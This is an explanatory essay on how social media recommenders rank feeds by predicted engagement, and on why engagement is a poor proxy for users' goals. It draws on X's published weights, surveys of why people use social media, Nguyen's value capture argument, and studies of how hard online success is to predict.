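# Engagement as a Stand-in for What Social Media Users Want

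## How a social media feed is ranked and what engagement means

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts a user sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). There are far more posts than one person could look at, so each platform uses a recommender, a system that chooses and orders the posts it shows each user. Recommenders on the large platforms work mainly by predicting how likely a user is to like, reply to, share or keep watching a post, and they put the posts with the highest estimates near the top.

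Engagement is user behaviour that a platform has recorded. It includes clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent, which counts even if the user presses nothing. Engagement-based ranking orders items by how much the system predicts the user will engage with them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares this with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without using predicted engagement.

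People open social media apps for their own purposes, and a platform mostly cannot tell whether they achieve them. It can record taps and time spent, so it uses these as a practical stand-in. Researchers have argued for years about how good a stand-in they are.

In a set of videos summarised in *Instagram chief shares algorithm insights and posting tips* (Hutchinson, 2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued that without ranking, the accounts that post most would overrun the feed, and that businesses post far more than ordinary people do. The point about volume holds regardless of Instagram's motives, because an account's share of a newest-first feed is its share of the posts. This gives platforms a reason to rank posts in some way, but it doesn't settle what the ranking should aim for.

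### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

Large platforms build their feeds in broadly the same steps. A search that takes little computation gathers candidate posts, a more computationally demanding model scores them, and a final step reorders the results (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*). These steps are easiest to follow on X, which has published much of its code.

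When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the system collects recent posts from the accounts she follows and searches the rest of the platform for posts by strangers. According to the documentation released with the code (X, 2026), the search represents the user and every post as lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and posts by accounts she has blocked. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, puts the pool at a few thousand candidates per request. The system selects 50 of them by score and shows her 35.

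Next, a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post, it predicts a separate probability for each kind of action the user might take. X says its engineers have removed every hand-made feature from the system, so the model's estimate of relevance comes from the user's recorded behaviour. The model scores each post independently of the others in the batch.

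A single number then has to come out of all these probabilities. The system multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Suppose the platform awarded w₁ points whenever the first action happened, w₂ points for the second, and so on. The score is then the average number of points the post would earn from this user. This is true even when the actions tend to occur together, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Some terms are predicted amounts instead of probabilities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend on the post. Lazar and colleagues note that on many platforms the sum also includes predicted survey answers and scores from classifiers that detect policy violations.

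The system sorts the posts by score, but the sorted list is rarely final. X multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625 and that of the third by about 0.44, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. JOPR describes a further pass that gives up some score to make neighbouring posts more varied.

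Finally, the platform logs how the user responded to the posts it showed her. It uses the log as her history at the next request and as training data for the next version of the model. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. Lazar and colleagues argue that these systems degrade sharply without a continuous record of clicks, likes and viewing time. The record contains reactions only to posts that an earlier version of the system selected.

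### Two posts in a potter's feed

A potter who posts videos of her work might want to sell pots, keep up with old friends and enjoy having an audience. One evening the recommender has two candidates for the top of her feed, a friend's news and a quarrel between two people she does not follow. The weights and predictions below are invented.

| | Weight | Friend's news: prediction | Points | Quarrel: prediction | Points |
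|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Seconds watched | 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Score | | | 1.70 | | 3.30 |

The quarrel scores 3.30 and the friend's news scores 1.70, so the potter sees the quarrel first. She is three times as likely to like the news, but comments and viewing time outweigh the likes.

If the predictions stay the same but the weights change to 1 for a like, 1 for a comment and 0.01 for a second watched, the friend's news scores 0.44 and the quarrel 0.42, so their order flips. The predictions could be perfectly accurate in both cases, because they only cover what the potter is likely to do. Somebody still has to decide how much each action should count.

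The potter's sales, friendships and audience are latent goals, which are ends she pursues that the platform does not observe directly. Her utility is a number for how well an outcome serves those goals. A week in which she sells six pots and has a long talk with an old friend would have higher utility than a week in which she sells none and wins an argument. The platform's logs don't record her utility, so the ranking system maximises the score instead. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the one that matters.

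People usually defend this proxy by appealing to revealed preference, meaning what an observer infers a person wants from her choices. Milli and colleagues write that engagement-based ranking can count as "optimizing for users' revealed preferences", since it treats engaging with an item as a sign of wanting to see it. A stated preference is what a person says she wants when asked. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets, including whether they wanted to see others like them. If the potter writes an angry reply to the quarrel and later says in a survey that she would rather not see such posts, her revealed and stated preferences conflict. The survey answer may not always be the better guide, and inferring preferences from behaviour also has limits. Lerman recommends that researchers measure behaviour, preference and value separately, because treating them as interchangeable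 risks mistaking engagement for welfare.

### What X discloses about its signals

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using ten predicted kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli and colleagues. X has since changed the list. It published new code on 20 January 2026, after its owner Elon Musk had promised a release and regular updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The documentation for the May release lists fifteen predicted actions, four of them unfavourable: marking a post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

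The working weights followed on 13 August. The table draws on *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the release, and on JOPR, who counts about sixty separate predictions in the August code.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
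| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Follow an external link | 0.2 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X's formula multiplies each weight by the probability that the viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have already taken it. Readers of the code missed this when they divided 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code on 14 August to explain the error. According to Antipov's account of the note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so the report term averages less than half the size of the like term despite its larger weight. Trade coverage such as *X algorithm insights highlight key posting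 strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) invites the same mistake by presenting the weights as points per action.

If we apply X's weights to the invented predictions for the potter, counting only likes, replies and seconds spent, her friend's news scores 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.39. The quarrel scores 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.73, or about 0.55 after the reduction for accounts she does not follow, so it still comes first. But if the model also predicted a one per cent chance that she would mark the quarrel "not interested", the penalty of 0.43 would drop it well below her friend's news.

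In July, X began to favour posts by people who follow each other, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, explained the change in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. He said the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, because angry replies brought people more of the same. He described the remedy as a 15x boost for friends' posts, but on JOPR's reading, the code adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, which makes it four times as large. If the potter and her friend follow each other, the friend's news now scores 0.99 and goes to the top, although neither of them has done anything different.

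These weights change often. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who goes through each release with the AI model Claude, reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 by December, when the weight for a like was 0.708. X has also written labels for posts that fish for replies, and says predicted replies to those posts no longer count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm that this change is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted frequent retuning in 2023, when Twitter had already updated its table of weights once since publishing it.

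Outsiders can learn only so much from the weights. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports experts' view that the publication of X's code was not very meaningful because the data behind the model remained unclear. The August release added training code, with synthetic data for experiments. Outsiders can use these to study how the system works, but not to work out what probabilities the live system would assign to a real potter on a given evening.

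### How teams choose the weights

The formula doesn't determine that 5 is the right weight for a reply. Engineers can start from a guess, but the standard way to compare two settings is an A/B test, in which the platform randomly assigns users to different versions of the product and compares the groups' averages. People who choose to switch to a chronological feed probably differ from those who never touch the setting, so a difference in their behaviour could come from the people or from the feed. Random assignment removes that ambiguity, apart from chance differences between the groups.

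Outside researchers have used the same design. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic group engaged more. Twitter's own randomised experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

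To choose a weight, a team runs the test on two formulas. Suppose, with invented figures again, that one million users keep a comment weight of 10 and another million get 5. Over the following weeks, the first group opens the app on an average of 4.20 days a week and the second on 4.21. If individuals vary with a standard deviation of 2 days, the standard error of the difference is √(2²/1,000,000 + 2²/1,000,000), or about 0.003 days. The observed gap of 0.01 days is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the team would probably adopt the lower weight. The gap is equivalent to one user in a hundred opening the app on one more day each week. Detecting a difference that small requires very large groups, which large platforms have.

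The outcome in this example is retention, or whether users come back over weeks or months. Milli and colleagues say that platforms use A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that do best on this measure. A platform can therefore use two proxies at once, ordering the posts in a feed by predicted reactions and choosing between ranking formulas by retention. Facebook and YouTube have both changed what they optimise for over the years.

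A test of this kind shows only the effect on whatever the team measured. If the team counted days of use, it learned whether the potter came back but not whether she sold a pot. Her sales are also harder to test, because her customers are spread across both groups. Suppose the new weights push pottery videos down the feeds of everyone in the second group. Every potter on the platform would lose buyers in that group, whichever group the potter was in, so comparing sellers in one group with sellers in the other would show almost no difference.

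## What people want from social media

To know whether a ranking formula helps the potter, a platform would have to know what she is trying to achieve. The same tap can come from a goal and the motive behind it, a habit, or a momentary impulse. A goal is an outcome that a person would count as success and would adjust her actions to bring about, such as selling enough pots to cover the rent. Her motive is the reason she has the goal, perhaps a wish for security or pride in living off her craft. A habit needs no outcome. If she opens the app out of habit whenever she sits down on the bus, she would keep doing so even if she stopped getting anything from it. A momentary impulse aims at something, such as having the last word in a quarrel, but she no longer cares about it by the next morning.

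Lasting and passing goals are hard to separate. In *Is that Insta worthy?*, Toh and Lee (2022) compared two goals people can have on Instagram: displaying their own good qualities and promoting other people's well-being. They measured these goals as stable dispositions in 126 people, then temporarily induced one or the other in an experiment with 201 people. In both studies, the goal of looking good was associated with a stronger preference for self-promoting posts over posts that help others. Toh and Lee measured what people intended to share, which may differ from what they would post. Still, if an experimenter can change someone's goal within one session, the potter may well share posts for different reasons on Monday and Tuesday.

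### What people say they use platforms for

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) gives the percentage of each platform's teenage users who cited each of seven reasons, major or minor, for using it.

| Reason | TikTok | Instagram | Snapchat |
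|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 96 | 91 | 87 |
| Knowing what is going on with friends and family | 66 | 84 | 86 |
| Connecting with people who share their interests | 75 | 78 | 73 |
| Keeping up with athletes or celebrities | 55 | 56 | 37 |
| Product reviews or recommendations | 58 | 48 | 32 |
| News | 45 | 39 | 26 |
| Politics | 29 | 28 | 19 |

The platforms differ more when we count only major reasons than they do in this table. On TikTok, 82 per cent called entertainment a major reason and 33 per cent said the same of friends and family. On Snapchat, 55 per cent chose entertainment and 64 per cent chose friends and family. Viewing time may therefore be decent evidence of success on one app but poor evidence on another, even for a teenager who uses both.

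The European Union's 2026 Eurobarometer survey shows a similar pattern. The Lisbon Council's *Main Reasons for Social Media Use Among Adolescents* (2026) charts the answers of 23,702 young people. Entertainment was the first reason for 27 per cent and one of the reasons for 57 per cent. Staying in contact with friends or family came next, at 23 and 53 per cent. Only 6 per cent put likes, comments or followers first, though 26 per cent included them among their reasons. The shares for all reasons add up to 301 per cent, so respondents gave about three answers each. Someone who wants three things from an app has to trade them off somehow, and the survey did not measure how respondents do this.

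Neither survey listed earning money as an answer, so they don't show how many young people hope to do so. They also leave out adults. Lotz (2026), in *What do you imagine I’ve done if I told you I spent*, describes hour-long interviews with 40 Australian adults, whose accounts of "two hours" on social media varied enormously. They most discussed and valued following a feed suited to their own interests, which Lotz calls a "personal media stream", and sharing things privately. Public posting mattered much less to them. Forty interviews can't establish how common each use is in the population, but they do show that the survey answer "entertainment" can cover very different uses. Lotz considers surveys poor tools for learning how and why people use media.

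### Followers, friendship and money

Suppose the potter's video of a tall vase collapsing on the wheel while she jokes about a useless former flatmate goes viral. She gains 8,000 followers, but none of them buys a pot. Two old friends send awkward messages, one asking whether she meant him. It is unclear whether this was a good week for her.

If a potter wants followers as future customers, each one is worth roughly the profit on a sale multiplied by the chance that he will buy something. Eight thousand followers who live so far away that they won't pay for shipping are worth almost nothing. If she can make only thirty pots a month and already sells them all, even keen new followers won't add to her income unless she raises her prices. But she may also enjoy having an audience, in which case the 8,000 are worth something to her even if they never buy anything. A larger audience can still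 be worse for her, for instance if she can no longer answer every comment as she used to.

Part of the appeal of followers may also come from having more of them than other people. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, observes that people do not usually leave a party with a ranked list of the best conversationalists. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, Nguyen points out that a Twitter user can instantly compare her popularity with anyone else's. If every potter on the platform gained 8,000 followers in the same week, our potter's rank would not change. Economists call a good positional when its value depends on how much of it others have, and no ranking formula can move everybody up. It is unclear how many people care about followers in this way. In the Lisbon Council's *Negative Perceptions of Social Media (Youth' and Parents' perceptions)* (2026), adolescents and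 parents both put the share of young people who compare themselves with others on social media at about 45 per cent, but the comparisons could be about looks or holidays as easily as followers.

Friendship is different because people mostly want it for its own sake. Someone the potter kept in touch with only because he bought a mug every Christmas would be a customer rather than a friend. Friends are useful too, but someone who values them only for that misses most of what friendship offers. More friendship is not always better either, since the potter has time for only so many long conversations in an evening. Her friendships do not get worse because another potter has more friends, but they do depend on what her friends want, which her own clicks cannot show.

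The Pew survey suggests that teenagers often use social media to keep up with friends without thinking it has helped their friendships. On TikTok, 66 per cent of teenage users go partly to know what is going on with friends and family, but only 24 per cent say the app has helped their friendships, and 72 per cent say it has neither helped nor hurt them. On Snapchat, where private messaging is more common, 86 per cent go partly for friends and family, and 44 per cent say it has helped their friendships. The figures are not strictly comparable, because only the first question included family, but the gap is wide on both apps.

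Money is the clearest example of a means. The potter wants it for rent, clay and time at the wheel, and she would rarely turn down more if she had to give up nothing to get it. A sale matters much more to her when she is one pot short of the rent than on the day after she has paid it. Other potters' earnings matter less to her than their follower counts, because her rent is the same whatever they earn. Money is also easy to measure, but the platform may have no record of her sales if she sells through her own website. X's formula gives a click on an external link, which might lead to her shop, less than half the weight of a like.

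These goals compete for the same posts and hours. Frequent sales posts may bring in money and bore her friends, while jokes about flatmates can do wonders for her following at a friend's expense. To compare the viral week with a quiet one in which she sold six pots and had a long talk with a friend, let f be the value to her of a thousand followers, s of a sale and t of the talk, and let a be the cost of the awkward messages. The viral week was better only if

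8f > 6s + t + a.

The inequality is easy to write, but she may have no idea whether it holds. Nguyen likewise sees no exact way to weigh a day's work against taking his children to the aquarium.

### Not knowing, not having weighed, not having decided

Suppose the potter knows she needs to sell eight pots by the end of the month, but the platform doesn't know this. This is an ordinary gap in its information, which it could fill by asking her. Her answer would be useful for as long as it stayed true.

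Working out what a user wants is harder if she wants both sales and friends but can't say how many sales would make up for an offended friend. The platform could make her give a number, but she might give a different one next week. It could instead show her pairs of imaginary weeks, with different numbers of sales and offended friends, and ask which week in each pair she would prefer. If her choices are consistent, they reveal how she weighs sales against friends, even though she couldn't state it herself. If her choices change with the wording of the question, she may not have a settled way of weighing them.

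A nineteen-year-old who has just started posting about her pottery may not have decided whether she wants a business, a hobby with an audience or neither. Neither a questionnaire nor more data on her past behaviour can reveal a preference she has not formed. She will probably form one by trying things and seeing how they suit her, so what she ends up wanting will depend partly on how her early posts are received. If the platform guesses that she wants an audience and finds her one, having it may lead her to want it.

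### When the count becomes the goal

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, sees the most danger in displayed numbers when people's goals are unsettled in this way. He defines value capture as a process that begins with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of those values, usually simplified and quantified, and this version then dominates her reasoning without her having adapted it to herself. In an interview quoted by Daily Nous (2026), he gives the example of a person who joins a platform to connect with people and becomes obsessed with likes or follows.

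1. People's lives go better when they adjust their values to their own circumstances, in the light of how living by those values turns out.
2. Large institutions need measures that work the same way for everyone, so individuals cannot adjust them.
3. People are tempted to adopt these measures as their own values, because the measures are clear and make success easy to compare and explain.
4. A person who adopts such a measure as it stands stops making the adjustments that premise 1 recommends.
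5. So her values will tend to fit her less well, and her life will tend to go worse.

For the first premise, Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram and on his own rock climbing. He was miserable when he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, but began to come home restored after he switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control. He supports the second premise with the historian Theodore Porter's work on measurement. The English hide was the amount of land needed to support a family, so its size varied with the soil, and only locals could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant administrator, but it doesn't measure whether the land can support a family. A like resembles an acre in this respect, and users cannot change how a platform counts it.

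Because the argument is about how well values fit, it applies even to people who knowingly choose the measure. Nguyen exempts anyone who keeps the measure subordinate to their own goals. For example, the potter might aim for more followers for three months, then check whether they have brought sales and drop the target if they haven't. He also accepts that the benefits of capture can outweigh its harms.

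Nguyen argues that likes are not a fair summary of users' many different values, even though each person who presses the button has their own reasons. People usually press it on first impression, so the total favours posts that please at once over those that grow on a reader. Nguyen adds that the total shows how many people approved of a post, but not how much it meant to any of them. This criticism seems right about likes, though it would not apply to every possible count, such as how many people returned to a post a month later. But Nguyen also argues that any measure built to work across a whole institution will be too rigid to serve as one person's values.

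Responding to an earlier version of the argument, Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, denies that oversimplified values always make life worse. Ridge thinks Nguyen confuses values that are inaccurate with values that harm the person who holds them. Someone at risk of alcoholism might ideally drink now and then. But each drink carries little risk, so if she decides case by case, she may keep saying yes until the accumulated risk is disastrous. The cruder belief that she must never drink is inaccurate but protects her. Our potter could have a milder version of this problem. Skipping one day's post does her almost no harm, but skipping every day closes the shop, so a target of one post a day could serve her better than a fresh decision each morning. Ridge's point holds as an exception, but it depends on the simple rule correcting a particular weakness, and a follower count shown to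 everyone will do that only by luck.

A bigger gap in the argument is that it doesn't show how often capture happens on social media. Nguyen's detailed evidence is about American law schools, where the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that many applicants came to care directly about a magazine's rankings. For Twitter, he gives examples but no measurements. In the Eurobarometer survey, 6 per cent put likes, comments or followers first, which does not suggest that most young users have replaced their goals with a score. Nguyen could answer that people whose values have been captured often still describe them the same way. A user may still say she wants to connect with people, but judge each post by its likes. That is plausible, and it means that surveys of people's reasons cannot settle the question. Better evidence would come from what people do when connection and likes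 conflict, such as whether they delete a post that delighted three close friends but got few likes. Many of the adults Lotz describes also seem less exposed to capture, because people who mainly watch and send private messages have few scores of their own to chase.

### Goals written as formulas

Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, made an unusually explicit attempt to write down what users want. They built a small simulated social network of 30 agents, each a language model playing a user, and gave the agents numerical rewards based on research into why people use social media. In each of 15 rounds, an agent took three actions, such as posting, commenting or sending a private message. Three of the rewards correspond to reasons in the surveys:

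- Social interaction = (1 − β) × sent/N + β × received/D
- Information seeking = (1 − β) × new topics/K + β × H/log K
- Self-presentation = (1 − β) × posts/N + β × F

Here N is the number of actions the agent takes in a round, and D is the number of comments and private messages exchanged in the whole network. K is the number of topics, and H is the entropy of the topics shown to the agent. H is zero if the topics are all the same and log K if they are spread evenly. F measures how well the agent's posts were received and equals ½(1 + tanh(x)), where x is likes minus dislikes per post, divided by the number of other users. Each reward has its own β, between 0 and 1, which sets the relative weight of its two parts.

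The self-presentation formula can score three ignored posts above one that everyone likes, a ranking few people who post to present themselves well would agree with. A post that all 29 other agents like gives F = 0.88, and one that nobody reacts to gives F = 0.50. With β at 0.5, an agent that spends its three actions on three ignored posts scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75. An agent that publishes one universally liked post and sends two private messages scores 0.5 × ⅓ + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.61. The ignored posts score higher for any β below about 0.64.

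The formula also compares agents with one another on messages received but, oddly, not on likes, where people might well care about rank. Messages count as a share of the network's total, so if an agent gets five messages and the other agents start exchanging more, its reward for social interaction falls. The formula gives a message from an old friend the same weight as one from a stranger, and a condolence the same weight as an insult. A separate reward for emotional support does score the tone of incoming messages, but it takes an average, so one kind message scores the same as twenty. The simulation also tracks how strong each tie between two agents has become, but none of the rewards includes that strength, although a lasting tie is closer to friendship than a count of messages is.

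The information formula gives agents a high score for being shown new and varied topics, whether or not they learn anything. A potter who spent a month mastering one difficult glaze would score close to zero.

Schneider and colleagues wanted agents that behave like users, a more modest aim than defining what is good for users, and they had some success. Rewards generally rose over the rounds, and when a language model judged how ties changed, several statistics of the resulting network often fell in or near the range for real networks. Rewards for information seeking were the easiest to improve, while those that depended on other agents were harder. Schneider and colleagues conclude that some objectives are unattainable in principle, because an agent would have to control other agents to achieve them. They also note that the simulation was small, with few repetitions, and that the agents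 started as strangers.

Neither entertainment, the top answer in both surveys, nor money has a formula here, although Schneider and colleagues list entertainment among the motives that earlier research found. The overall reward is a weighted sum of the separate ones, with weights chosen by the researcher. In principle, anyone could add a term for the potter's sales that levels off once her rent is paid, but they would need to know her rent. And because the parts are added separately, the sum could not express that new followers are worth more to her when she has pots left to sell.

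## Why the effect of an action on a user's goals is hard to predict

Suppose the potter has decided that her only goal this month is to sell pots, and she is wondering whether to post a video of herself opening the kiln. Her goal is clear, but she still needs to know how posting the video would affect her sales, and neither she nor the platform can easily find out.

Researchers often set out such a problem with states and actions. Her state, s, is her situation in every respect that matters to her goals, including her followers, friendships, savings and unsold pots. An action, a, is something she could do, such as posting, replying or following someone. Chance affects what happens next, so P(s′ | s, a) stands for the probability that she ends up in state s′ if she takes action a in state s. On social media this probability also depends on the ranking system, r, and on what everyone else is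 doing, b. The expected utility of an action is

Σ P(s′ | s, a, r, b) × U(s′),

where the sum runs over all the states she might end up in, and U(s′) is her utility in each. The effect of posting is this sum for posting minus the same sum for not posting. She will only ever see the result of one of the two.

The platform knows r and records much of b, but it may have no record of the potter's sales. She has those figures, but she can't see how the system scored her video for each viewer or which other posts it competed with.

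### Deciding whether to post one video

The figures below are invented. "Extra" means in addition to what she would have gained without posting.

| What happens to the video | Probability | Extra followers | Extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people see it | 0.90 | 5 | 0 |
| It does well among pottery fans | 0.09 | 100 | 1 |
| It goes viral | 0.01 | 8,000 | 12 |

On average, the video brings 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 12 = 0.21 extra sales. At a profit of $20 a pot, that is worth $4.20. If she values her editing time at $5, she shouldn't post it. But if the chance of going viral is 2 per cent instead of 1, the average rises to 0.33 sales, or $6.60, and she should post it.

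Her own experience will hardly help her tell whether each video has a 1 or a 2 per cent chance of going viral. At two videos a week, she needs about a year to post a hundred. The chance that exactly one of them goes viral is 37 per cent at the lower rate and 27 per cent at the higher one, so a single hit in a year would be almost no evidence for one rate over the other.

The ranking system will also have changed by then. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) models how engagement with a post on X grows over time, but doesn't predict which posts will go viral. Its fitted values apply only to November 2025 to January 2026, when the researchers collected the data, because any change to X's algorithm may alter the pattern.

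Even a correct figure for this month's sales would leave out later sales. The 8,000 followers become part of her state, and some of them may buy a pot at Christmas. A full calculation would have to cover many later posts, each with its own uncertain probabilities.

### When success is too rare to learn from

A computer program that posts every hour gets more practice than the potter, but it faces the same difficulty. Levine, Mann and Mannor (2015), in *Actively Learning to Attract Followers on Twitter*, gave programs control of 60 Twitter accounts for about a month. Every hour, each program chose a recent tweet containing the word "baseball" and retweeted it. The aim was to gain followers, but new followers came too rarely for the programs to learn much from them alone. Levine and colleagues therefore made up a substitute reward:

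reward = 100 × new followers + 10 × new followers of the tweet's author + 10 × likes + retweets

This gave the programs feedback more often. It also made a tweet with ten likes and no new follower count as much as one that gained a follower. The likes and retweets were for someone else's tweet, and many of them would probably have come anyway.

Twenty accounts that retweeted tweets at random ended with an average of 41.1 followers. Twenty that used one learning method averaged 41.6, which was not significantly different, and twenty that used a second method averaged 44.95, which was significantly more than the random accounts (p = 0.03, one-sided). The second method also learned from how other people responded to tweets it had not retweeted. Its advantage was about four followers after more than 600 retweets, and nearly all of it appeared in the last two weeks.

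Levine and colleagues got better predictions by training a model on short stretches of an account's history than by training it on the whole history, which suggests that people's responses were changing over time. Pooling data from different accounts made predictions worse, even with twenty times as many examples. If the same is true of pottery, the potter can't make up for her lack of data by waiting to collect more or by using other potters' data.

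Some effects are common enough to measure within a week. In *Penetrating a Social Network*, Que, Rajagopalan and Zaman (2018) ran Twitter accounts for six Moroccan artists seeking to promote their work. Five of the accounts each approached between 150 and 220 people, using one method per account. Following someone led that person to follow back about 14 per cent of the time, and retweeting them did so about 5 per cent of the time. Doing both led to a follow-back nearly 30 per cent of the time, more than the two rates added together. The sixth account posted art without approaching anyone and got no response.

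People were also more likely to follow back if several accounts they already followed were following the artist. The artist's follower count made no clear difference up to 10,000, although those followers were mostly bots that the researchers had obtained through an online service. Each approach was tried from only one account, so differences between the accounts may explain part of the gap between approaches. Que and colleagues counted follows, which are only a step toward sales for an artist hoping to sell.

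### When a user can learn what followers want

Likes are far more frequent than sales, so a user might at least learn what her followers enjoy. De, Singla and colleagues (2019), in *Can A User Anticipate What Her Followers Want?*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, a user picks a topic c for each post, and each follower v responds with a fixed probability q that depends on the follower and the topic. The user gives weight aᵥ to a response from follower v and weight aᵤ to her own liking for the topic, xc. The expected value of a post on topic c is then

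Σ aᵥ × qcv + aᵤ × xc.

If she knew every q, she would always post on the topic with the highest total. Since she doesn't, she has to balance posting what has worked so far (exploitation) against trying other topics to learn about them (exploration).

Suppose the potter's followers like glazing videos slightly more than throwing videos, but her first glazing video does badly by chance. If she always posts on the topic she currently estimates to be best, she may never film glazing again and so never discover the mistake. De and colleagues measure the resulting loss as regret, the gap between what the user gets and what she would have got by choosing the best topic throughout. They prove that regret under this rule can grow in proportion to the number of posts.

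She can do better by allowing for her uncertainty. Before each post, she randomly draws a response rate for each topic from the range that past responses make plausible, then posts on the topic with the highest draw. A topic she has rarely tried has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and she tries it again. Under this rule, her regret grows with the logarithm of the number of posts, and that logarithm only doubles between 100 posts and 10,000. If she can also see how her followers respond to other potters' posts, she learns about glazing without filming it, and her regret stops growing.

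These results depend on followers' tastes staying fixed, but responses to the baseball accounts seemed to shift within a month. In the model, every follower also sees every post and decides whether to respond. In a ranked feed, a follower who didn't respond to the glazing video may never have seen it, so the potter can easily mistake a low ranking for a lack of interest.

De and colleagues then tested whether real users respond to feedback by checking whether followers' past responses helped predict a user's next topic. In three Twitter datasets from 2009, covering 178 people who mostly tweeted about politics, they concluded that 53, 64 and 82 per cent of users responded to feedback. In three Reddit datasets from May 2015, covering about 8,000 people, the figures were 28, 42 and 43 per cent.

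Chance is an unlikely explanation because the threshold for statistical significance was very strict (p = 10⁻⁸). A shared cause is more plausible. One of the Twitter sets concerned the 2009 Iranian election, and a dramatic day in Tehran could have led followers to retweet a user's posts about Iran and the user to write more of them, even if she never looked at her retweets. The samples also consisted of active users who already got regular responses, and on Reddit, feedback meant a reply, which could have been an insult. The percentages are therefore decent evidence that feedback and later posts are linked among active users, but a poor estimate of how many people in general are guided by feedback. The method also estimates the weights aᵥ, which means inferring a person's goals from behaviour, and that has its own problems.

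### How much of popularity is luck

Even if the potter knew her followers' tastes exactly, a video's success would depend partly on who happened to see it first. The clearest evidence comes from *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the download counts started at zero.

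The same song could do very differently in different worlds. The songs most popular among people who chose independently rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but those in between could have almost any level of success. The songs were identical and the groups comparable, so better information about either could not have removed the differences. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the counts, an example of cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more success.

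In a second version, Salganik and colleagues listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The songs' success became both more unequal and less predictable. A feed that ranks posts with early engagement higher could likewise make one of two equally good pottery videos more popular than the other, and make it harder to predict which. The experiment was much simpler than a social network, but the researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets.

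Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, measured how well success on Twitter, meaning how often a tweet is retweeted, can be predicted. They took 852 million tweets containing links, posted in February 2015, and used information available before each tweet was posted to predict its retweets. They scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect score, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

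| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| The content, including how the same link did before | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as follower count | Nearly 0.2 |
| The above user facts, the user's topics and past retweets | 0.42 |
| The best model, on tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

Most of the predictive power came from the user's past success. Past success helps predict which users will do well, but it is much less useful for deciding what to post. The potter's record is part of her state, and it is the same whether she posts the kiln video or the glazing video. To choose between them, she has to go by their content, which predicted almost nothing.

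Crude measurements may explain some of the missing half, since Martin and colleagues described content mainly by its website, subject and topic. They argue that much of it is luck, because adding more features to past success barely improved their predictions. They also simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users. Predictions in the simulation could be far more accurate than on Twitter when each post's appeal was known exactly, but small errors in that knowledge made them much less accurate.

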